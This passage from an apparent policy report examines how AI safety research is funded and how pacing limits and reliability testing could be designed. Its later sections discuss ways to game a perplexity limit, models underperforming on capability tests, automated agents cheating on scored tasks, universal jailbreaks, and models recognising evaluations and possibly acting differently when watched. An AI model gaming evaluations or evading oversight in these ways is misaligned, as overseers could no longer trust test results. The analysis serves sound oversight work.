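In 2025 Coefficient accounted for 72 per cent of the total in Manifund's list. If it had halved its giving, the other funders would have had to give 2.3 times as much as they did to make up the difference. Coefficient plans to give far more in 2026, but its share should still fall to 54 per cent because giving by the others should grow even faster. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* points out that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing fame has not yet brought in much money from new funders.

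The funders also overlap. Moskovitz's money reaches grantees through at least three of the organisations in the table and Tallinn's through two. The founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences' programme, and the head of the Transformative AI Fund, one of the smaller funders, is also an evaluator at Lightcone Commons. A researcher rejected by one funder may therefore meet some of the same people at the next.

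Coefficient Giving is trying to widen its donor base. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that donors other than Good Ventures (Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation) gave over $200 million through Coefficient in 2025, more than double the previous year's amount. But that money covers all causes, including global health, and is about a fifth of everything Coefficient directed. Astralis pools money from over a dozen donors so that none of them dominates, and it takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees.

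Much of the wealth behind these grants has been tied to AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, announced in 2021, and the other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Macroscopic). They may have sold or given away their shares since. The OpenAI Foundation's main asset is its stake in OpenAI.

These ties could affect trustworthiness research in two ways. First, when AI shares rise, donors have more to give just as companies have more to spend on capability, which helps safety funding keep pace. If the shares fall, grants may shrink even though hundreds of millions of people still use the models. Second, a donor with shares in a developer has a conflict of interest, and might prefer research that reassures the public to research that leads to strict limits.

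Tallinn's record counts against a simple version of the second worry. His priorities for SFF include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could reduce the value of an AI company. Critics might reply that a donor can sincerely favour regulation and still be reluctant to fund an attack on a company he helped start. The grant lists cannot settle this, because they do not include the proposals that donors turned down.

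Coefficient addressed part of the criticism in October 2026. It sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies instead of making a grant. By default, it and Good Ventures now donate all their shares in those companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies affected by the AI policy work it funds. This change doesn't cover shares that donors hold personally, or help a grantee that gets most of its budget from Coefficient and would hesitate to criticise it.

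Funders can also base decisions on what their grantees say in public. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a days-old recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements. Private donors are entitled to do this, and SFF published its reason, but each funder's preferences matter more when a field has so few funders.

### Help from the companies under study

Besides the computing credits from OpenAI and Google, the Princeton experiment had support from Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving and several university programmes, according to the team's Princeton University web page. Running 15 agents five times on each of 191 tasks takes more than 14,000 runs, not counting those with varied wording or broken tools. Few university groups could easily pay for that at commercial prices.

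There is no sign that donating credits led to better results for a company. Anthropic does not appear among the donors, yet its Claude models scored best on calibration, and the main finding is not favourable to any of the companies. Fixing the metrics in advance also left less room for favouritism, intended or not.

Company support could also influence which questions get studied, and this would be harder to detect. Researchers who expect to need credits again may avoid questions that would annoy the company, and a company can decline to support a study it expects to dislike. Neither is visible in the published results. Someone looking for this effect would have to compare the studies companies supported with the requests they refused, and only the companies have a complete record of the refusals.

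Companies also pay for research through shared funds. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, started an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in 2023. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, including Apollo Research, which received money for tools to catch AI agents that pursue hidden aims. The fund now appears to be winding down. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, announced a $5 million fund in September 2026 that pays for researchers' time, model use and access to those experts. Small companies can apply only if they don't sell AI training data.

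A shared fund makes researchers somewhat more independent of the developers whose models they study, particularly if outsiders choose the recipients. The model credits that Schmidt Sciences offers do the same, because researchers deal with the foundation rather than the company. Neither arrangement gives researchers a right of access. A company can still close an account, change its terms or withhold an unreleased model, and a larger grant would not overcome those restrictions.

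## Proposals for keeping trustworthiness research in step with capability

When funding for trustworthiness research grows more slowly than spending on capability, its share can shrink very quickly. Suppose a country spends $10 billion a year on AI capability and $200 million, or 2 per cent as much, on trustworthiness research. If capability spending doubles each year and trustworthiness funding grows by 30 per cent, the ratio after t years is

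ratio = 2% × (1.3/2)^t,

which comes to about 0.36 per cent after four years. The researchers would have $571 million, almost three times what they started with, but capability spending would have reached $160 billion. Keeping the ratio at 2 per cent would take $3.2 billion.

The falling ratio matters more for some kinds of work than for others. Each new model needs testing, so the cost of testing rises with the number of models and the range of things they can do. But a lie-detection method that worked on any model would be useful no matter how much companies spent on capability. Most proposals would increase trustworthiness funding, while a newer group would slow capability progress instead. The table lists the funding proposals.

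| Proposal | Who pays | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of research budgets | Developers and public funders | Each year's budget |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | A government decision |
| Levy | Developers or buyers of AI chips | Buying chips, training models or earning revenue |
| Prize or purchase commitment | A government or donor | A result that meets a target set in advance |
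| Liability | The developer at fault | Harm, followed by a successful claim |
| Compulsory insurance | All developers covered | A regular premium |

### A fixed share of research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety, and argued that training bigger models is unlikely on its own to solve problems such as dishonesty and unpredictable behaviour in new situations. With a fixed share, safety funding would grow at the same rate as the rest of the budget.

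Giving safety a third of research computing power might slow capability research less than one would expect. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that starts with 50 per cent of its computing power in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. In the baseline, the pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of the computing power it gets. If safety received a third of the research total, its share of the company's computing power would rise from 5 to about 18 per cent, and capability's would fall from 50 to about 37 per cent. Capability research would then initially run at √(36.7/50), or about 86 per cent, of its former pace.

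The company could take the computing power from its customers instead. Capability would then advance on schedule and customers would get less service. Gan finds that the better source depends mainly on what happens once capability research is finished. If the computing power it no longer needs can go straight to customers, delaying that moment costs them a lot, and it is cheaper to take the power from customers now. But one frontier company's 2026 accounts put at least 73 per cent of its computing costs outside paying customers. With so much going to research, a cut there causes little delay, and the model favours taking the power from capability research. It also favours doing safety work early, because early knowledge reduces every later risk. (Under the paper's main scenario, early safety work at customers' expense lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The 75 per cent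 is an assumption, so the result says more about timing than about the actual danger.)

OpenAI tried a fixed share in 2023, when it pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the Superalignment team, which was to lead the work, less than a year later. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never provided the 20 per cent and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Tech Brew cites later reporting by the *New Yorker* that the team got around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI has since described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety research in general. Without figures for all its safety work, outsiders can't tell whether it met that broader commitment.

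A pledge meant to keep pace with capability has to be a share of current computing power. OpenAI's pledge covered only computing power secured by mid-2023, and according to Quartz, one person said the company never made clear whether it meant 20 per cent of that fixed amount each year for four years or 5 per cent a year. If OpenAI's total computing power doubled every year, the first reading would average about 5 per cent of everything the company used over the four years, and the second 1.3 per cent.

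The one-third target also needs a definition of safety. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues include robustness, interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, less biased models and defences against misuse. This list is broad enough that a company could meet part of the target by relabelling work it had already planned, a form of safetywashing. Inspectors would find this hard to catch. As Gan notes, cloud providers can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and genuine safety research sometimes improves capability too.

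Auditors inside the company would have a better chance of measuring the share of its computing power that goes to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing power, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators the kind of access that its own risk assessors have. Evaluators could sort projects by a published definition, applied the same way every year. They would still disagree about individual projects, but a company could no longer raise its safety share just by renaming a department.

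### Public funding and levies

Governments can pay for research that companies have little reason to support. But government funding doesn't rise automatically with private investment, and legislators may cut it when other needs seem more urgent.

Revenue from a levy on AI spending would rise automatically as that spending grew. Gan mentions one version, a tax on AI chips to fund safety research, which the economist Charles Jones has raised as a question. As an illustration of scale, 1 per cent of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 would have been about $2.9 billion, five times what the philanthropic funders in the previous section gave that year. A levy would also avoid the personal ties between donors and AI companies.

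Developers might respond to the levy by building their data centres in countries without one. This seems unlikely at 1 per cent, since differences in electricity prices and in the wait for a grid connection probably matter more. The risk grows with the rate, however. If the levy applied to chips, a hospital running a small model would pay the same rate as a company training a frontier model. A levy on very large training runs would be better targeted, but would miss capability gains that come from other uses of computing power.

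Like donations, the revenue would fall in a slump, but the body that received it could save some in good years. It would be harder to stop a finance ministry from spending the money on something else.

### Prizes and purchase commitments

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues suggest supplementing ordinary research grants with prizes and advance purchase commitments. Funders pay grants before anyone knows whether the researchers' ideas work, but they pay prizes only for success. An advance purchase commitment is similar to a prize, except that the funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. In 2009, for example, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, which gave manufacturers a reason to expand production.

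Prizes and purchase commitments both need a measurable target, and a poorly chosen one can reward a useless program. A program that labelled every record unsafe would have won a prize for an F1 score of 0.65 on R-Judge, one of the safety tests described earlier. A government that wanted dependable agents could instead promise to buy one for processing benefit claims if it made the right decision in five out of five attempts on cases the developer had never seen, and referred doubtful cases to staff. The government would also have to limit referrals, or an agent could pass by referring every case.

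Even a well-designed prize target covers only failures that people already know how to describe, which excludes kinds of deception that no one has thought of. Small research groups may also be unable to work for two years without knowing whether they will be paid. Prizes are therefore best suited to known faults with agreed tests, and grants are better suited to other research.

### Liability and insurance

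Liability gives developers a reason to spend their own money on prevention. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3 to 1 per cent. It prevents $20 million of harm on average, so a developer that has to pay for all the damage should buy it. But a start-up with only $200 million can't lose more than that. The safeguard saves its owners only $4 million on average, so they won't buy it.

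Compulsory insurance could correct this, because the insurer would have to cover the full billion and could charge careful developers less. To set premiums, though, insurers need to know how often systems fail and how costly the failures are. Developers don't publish the usage figures needed, but insurers could require them as a condition of cover. That requirement might help research as much as the premiums would help safety. However, no private insurer could cover the largest catastrophes that worry AI researchers.

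Courts also have to decide who is at fault when nobody can explain why a model did something. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose holding developers responsible for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, including harm from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour they could not predict. A draft American bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues.

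One fair criticism of liability is that it would give companies more legal reasons for secrecy. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by requiring disclosure whether or not a company expects a lawsuit. Liability also steers money towards preventing harm that a victim can prove. An airline passenger who was wrongly charged can sue, but nobody has a claim when research on supervising future systems is neglected, so that research would need other funding.

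### Whether the field could use more money

A large increase in funding would help only if there were people and projects to spend it on. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) gives a forum user's estimate of how much the field could absorb. In its base case, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, mainly because the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders would by then be able to sell shares. The field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion of that. Its capacity would catch up with funding in 2033, after about $20 billion had gone unused, been postponed or gone into training and new organisations.

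The model describes a scenario rather than a forecast, and its starting point already looks too low. Its figure for total funding in 2025 is $0.22 billion, which is less than Coefficient Giving alone committed that year. Coefficient's planned commitments for 2026 exceed the model's figure for what the whole field could use in 2028. Part of the difference comes from the model's stricter definition of AI safety and from grants that cover several years. Even so, funders seem to be finding uses for money faster than in the model, although the commitments don't show whether the money is used well.

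The model may overestimate how fast the field's capacity will grow after 2028. Its figures imply growth of about 49 per cent a year between 2028 and 2035. The headcount estimates in the previous section put growth in recent years at 26 to 40 per cent, and those estimates were probably too high. At 40 per cent a year, the field would catch up in 2034, and at 26 per cent, not until 2037.

The shortage of projects also varies between funders, since small open funds still reject applicants their own reviewers endorsed. The field might absorb money for computing power more easily than money for salaries, because one researcher with a large computing budget can run far more experiments. How much it could absorb this way depends on how much of the research AI can do.

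### AI systems as safety researchers

AI can already do some trustworthiness research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues report on AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If this holds for frontier models, a funder could pay for more research without waiting for universities to train more people.

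Choosing what to work on is a different skill. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing would average 50 per cent and usually score between about 40 and 60, so even the best result is only weak evidence of any judgement. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

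With so few pairs, a score somewhat below 50 per cent doesn't show that Astra judges worse than chance or worse than older models. The experts' labels are also imperfect, as other humans would often disagree with them. Still, the models show no sign here of having improved at this kind of judgement, although they have improved enormously at mathematics and programming.

The two findings are consistent. Chen and colleagues gave their agents failures that a test could score, so the agents could try many methods and keep what worked. Nobody can score a research proposal that way before the research is done. AI labour should therefore be most useful for the same problems that suit prizes, and people would still have to choose the research directions. An automated researcher working towards a score may also cheat, as agents did in the tests of successive models, so somebody has to check for that.

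Companies can use the same agents for capability research. Unless AI is better at safety work than at capability work, automation speeds up both and leaves the gap between them about the same.

### Slowing capability instead

If trustworthiness research can't keep up with capability, developers could give it more time by slowing down. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes three ways to pace AI development: limiting resources such as computing power, requiring developers to meet safety standards before they continue, and capping how much progress they make in a given period. Unlike a pause, pacing lets development continue at a chosen speed.

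On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

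Slowing AI development also has risks. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model, which is the same at any speed, from the danger of using a model, which builds up month by month. A slower pace means more months at each level of capability, and so more danger from use. Whether slowing down makes people safer overall depends on how much researchers learn in the extra time.

Setting a limit also requires choosing what to measure. Eight days before the essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specified milestone.

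### What perplexity measures

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Later training, much of it reinforcement learning, teaches it to solve problems, write working code and act as an assistant. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage. If the model gave the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the tokens that actually came next in a text it had not seen before, then

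log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the right token a 50 per cent chance would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI's models have since gone below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but nobody has a theory of which ability appears at which value.

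*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the measure has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Anyone can collect fresh text to test on. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls it an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

### Why the choice of measure matters

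Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki on 4 December. He objected to basing a limit on loss, mainly because loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining. The table gives the figures from his post for four OpenAI models, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability index combines results from many tests.

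| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same log-perplexity, but o3 scores 22 points higher on capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest log-perplexity of the four models but is the third most capable. A minimum log-perplexity of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their capability scores were 130, 133 and 140.

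*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's level would have hardly affected OpenAI in that period, when it developed models that reason step by step. The limit would have started to constrain the company with GPT-5.3, when pretraining began to improve quickly again.

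Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of the loophole from 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. He fitted a line to predict a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 per cent of the progress (interval 35 to 75) would have continued under a limit on log-perplexity. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into later training, so a limit would slow them by less than half. Ivanov adds that the result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models.

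Kaplan's second objection, according to oaoage, is that developers can change the measured loss by how they set up training or format the test. Normally they want a low loss, but under a limit they would want to report a high one, and it is easy to make a model look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. A single token with a probability of zero is enough to make perplexity infinite. A less obvious trick would be to blend the model's predictions with 10 per cent random noise, which the developer could remove afterwards. That multiplies most probabilities by about 0.9 and raises the log-perplexity by as much as 0.105, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

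Auditors who could read the training code would notice anything so crude. Larsen and colleagues worry more about honest ambiguity, for instance when a company changes how it splits text into tokens or trains its models to predict several tokens at once. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so for now only the trends can be compared between companies. A neutral body could partly fix this by testing every company's models on the same text.

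The third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. The evidence on cheating in earlier sections partly supports this.

Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still favour a limit, provided a reasonable third party enforces it. They see an incomplete standard as a starting point to which developers could add other measures. They worry more about an overhang, in which companies keep discovering better training methods without using them and capability could jump when somebody lifts or breaks the limit. The discoveries could also leak to competitors. They propose restricting that research too, although they think the time gained by the limit would probably be worth having even without this restriction.

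Kaplan would rather combine several measures, covering overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These relate more directly to what people fear, but they are harder to define, and a company could train a model to underperform on a capability test much as it could inflate a loss. Combining them makes cheating harder because a company would have to manipulate all of them consistently.

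Pachocki's proposal would use perplexity to determine when developers have to stop, and the dispute has concerned only that part. Developers could resume once people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a milestone, but nobody has yet said how to measure that ability. Scores on many safety tests rise with general capability. If the milestone were a score on one of those tests, developers could reach it by making their models more capable in ways the perplexity limit doesn't cover. The measure for resuming therefore needs at least as much work as the measure for stopping.

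Voluntary limits also depend on every leading developer joining, a difficulty that weakened earlier promises to pause. A law could bind them all, at least within one country. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would allow the US government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of the tasks that agents can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times in that period, from about a week of human work to more than seven months.

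## How much confidence testing alone can give

An insurer or regulator can most simply estimate how often an AI system fails by running it many times and counting the failures. A few hundred runs without a failure can show that an agent probably fails in less than one task in 100. But the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the reliability one wants to show, and for the most dangerous uses nobody could run enough tests. The calculation also depends on assumptions that often don't hold for AI systems.

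### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent completes n tasks without a failure. If the tasks are independent and the agent has the same chance p of failing each one, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence, one sets this probability to 0.05 and solves for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

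−np ≈ −3, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

p ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. So 300 clean runs support a claim of at most 1 per cent, and a claim of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. The result is an upper limit, not an estimate, and an agent with 300 clean runs may fail once in 150 tasks or never. (The limit of 8.8 per cent given earlier for Claude Opus 4.7's 40 clean scenarios is slightly higher than 3/40 because it uses 97.5 per cent confidence.)

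A single failure in n runs raises the upper limit on the agent's failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 470 runs to support the same 1 per cent limit. Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that fails once in 200 tasks has half the failure rate that a 1 per cent limit allows, but only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. An agent would need a failure rate almost 60 times lower than the limit to have a 95 per cent chance of passing.

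### Why testing cannot reach aviation's standard

Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is less extreme than it sounds. If a system just meets the limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets the limit would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

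Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, reached the same conclusion at about the same time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

Finding and fixing faults one by one does not solve the problem, because the faults that show up often disappear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini report that after 40 failures of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

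Engineers also hoped to have several programs, written by separate teams, vote on each answer. If each of three programs fails on one input in a million and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment that tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Using one AI model to check another has the same problem if the two learned from similar text. Showing that a pair of models fails together at most once in a million tasks would require testing the pair on 3 million tasks.

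Testing is much easier when a system makes few decisions and testers can check each one quickly. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, a program that receives one input a month could meet the one-in-a-billion standard after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible in simulation, but warn that the main doubt then becomes whether the test software is correct and judges answers correctly. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI agent at once, but judging what they do is often slow. A person who spent five minutes checking each of 300,000 runs would need 25,000 hours.

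### Failure-free miles for self-driving cars

The best-known use of the 3/n rule concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to prove that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, showing with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars match that rate would take 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. When the report came out, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

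Measuring the death rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. To measure it to within 20 per cent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)², which would take 8.8 billion miles if self-driving cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers. Injury rates are easier to study because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Driving 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

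Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. Strigini defends this conclusion in a mailing-list discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, but notes that the calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

### What earlier evidence can add

Someone who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for T hours without failing can't predict much. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for one natural way of representing complete ignorance, the chance that the system runs for another t hours without failing is

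T / (T + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000 hours. An assessor needs other evidence, such as experience with similar systems, to justify greater confidence.

Bayesian inference combines such evidence with test results. Normally the assessor has to draw a curve that gives the probability of every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor commits to only one or two points on the curve and assumes the worst about the rest.

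Suppose experience makes an assessor 90 per cent sure that a new agent fails at most once in 10,000 tasks, and a customer needs a rate of at most 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, the whole 90 per cent belongs to a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. The other 10 per cent belongs to a rate just above 1 in 1,000, because a slightly inadequate agent is the kind most likely to pass the test. After n clean runs, the assessor's confidence that the agent is good enough is at least

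0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n).

This reaches 95 per cent after about 830 runs. Without the earlier evidence, the 3/n rule requires 3,000. (The two kinds of 95 per cent do not mean quite the same thing, since only the Bayesian one is a probability that the claim is true.)

But if the customer needs a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, no number of clean runs will help. In the worst case, an inadequate agent's failure rate is just above 1 in 10,000, so it passes the tests almost as often as an adequate one, and confidence stays at 90 per cent. A claim of such a low failure rate therefore needs strong evidence from before the tests.

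That evidence is hard to get. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if nothing was known about a development method beforehand, and all n systems it has produced have succeeded, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify the 90 per cent in the example. However, each of the eight would need about 30,000 clean runs to confirm that it met the 1-in-10,000 standard, and the new system would have to be similar to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for software. AI developers have much the same difficulty, since new models under pressure to reach a target behaved worse than their predecessors almost as often as they behaved better.

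### How AI systems break the assumptions

The 3/n rule assumes that every run is independent, but testers often run an agent on the same task several times. If they run each of 60 tasks five times and the agent always repeats its first result, the 300 runs are worth only 60, and the limit is 5 per cent instead of 1. In general, n runs in groups of m are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent runs, where r is the correlation between results on the same task. With r at 0.5, the 300 runs are worth 100. Failures in real use are not independent either. Thousands of customers may use the same model, so a change to one popular website could make all their agents fail on the same day. A low average failure rate gives no warning of this.

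The test tasks also have to resemble the real ones. Suppose that 1 per cent of a company's requests are of an unusual kind that its agent gets wrong half the time. The agent's true failure rate is then at least 0.5 per cent, but if the test contains no such requests, the agent could pass a million runs. A mismatch can also make a system look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions that agents made in real use. All six models they studied did better in real use, so a failure rate from a safety test does not apply directly to real work.

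Each update restarts the count of tasks completed without a failure. As Littlewood and Strigini note, even an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a worse one, and the only way to rule this out by testing is to run the system for a long time again. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 about two months later. A customer running 1,000 tasks a day without a failure could support a claim of a failure rate below 1 in 20,000 in those two months before having to start again. Old results still provide some evidence about a new version, but how much depends on how similar the versions are.

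Outside testers don't always examine the model that customers get. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, known as AISI. AISI also first examined an early version of Mythos Preview that differed substantially in ability from the final one, according to the LessWrong post *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*.

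Attackers also make failure rates misleading, because they don't choose their inputs at random. If one prompt in 10 million gets past a model's safeguards, ordinary users may never come across it, but an attacker who finds it once can keep using it. For this kind of failure, the effort an attack takes is more informative than a failure rate. A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that AISI's testers found some way round the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they took to find a universal jailbreak, which works for many kinds of harmful request, rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. A determined attacker can still spend that long.

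### Models that recognise a test

AI models, unlike a reactor's protection system, may behave better in a test because they are being watched. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, has become common. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that it rose in Chinese models from almost nothing to nearly the level in American models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models in which the laboratory Neo Research found it.

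*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by AISI in December, describes a test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

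The 96 per cent does not mean that Mythos 5.2 was sure it was in a test, or that it behaved differently as a result. A model might also suspect a test during ordinary work, and if it did so in 90 per cent of real tasks, the suspicion would hardly help it tell tests from real work. Judging how well it can tell them apart would therefore require a comparable figure for real tasks.

The finding does reduce what a clean record can prove. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 test runs but considers in 960 of them that it may be in a test. If the suspicion affects its behaviour, only the other 40 runs show how it behaves without it, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.3 to about 7.5 per cent. At that rate, collecting 300 unsuspecting runs would take 7,500 runs in total. The unsuspecting runs might also be unusual in other ways, such as having very simple tasks.

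The important question is whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes awareness from invariance, which means that a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. An invariant model could recognise every test and the results would still be valid. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of the transcripts got a score meaning that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed or whether it got better or worse.

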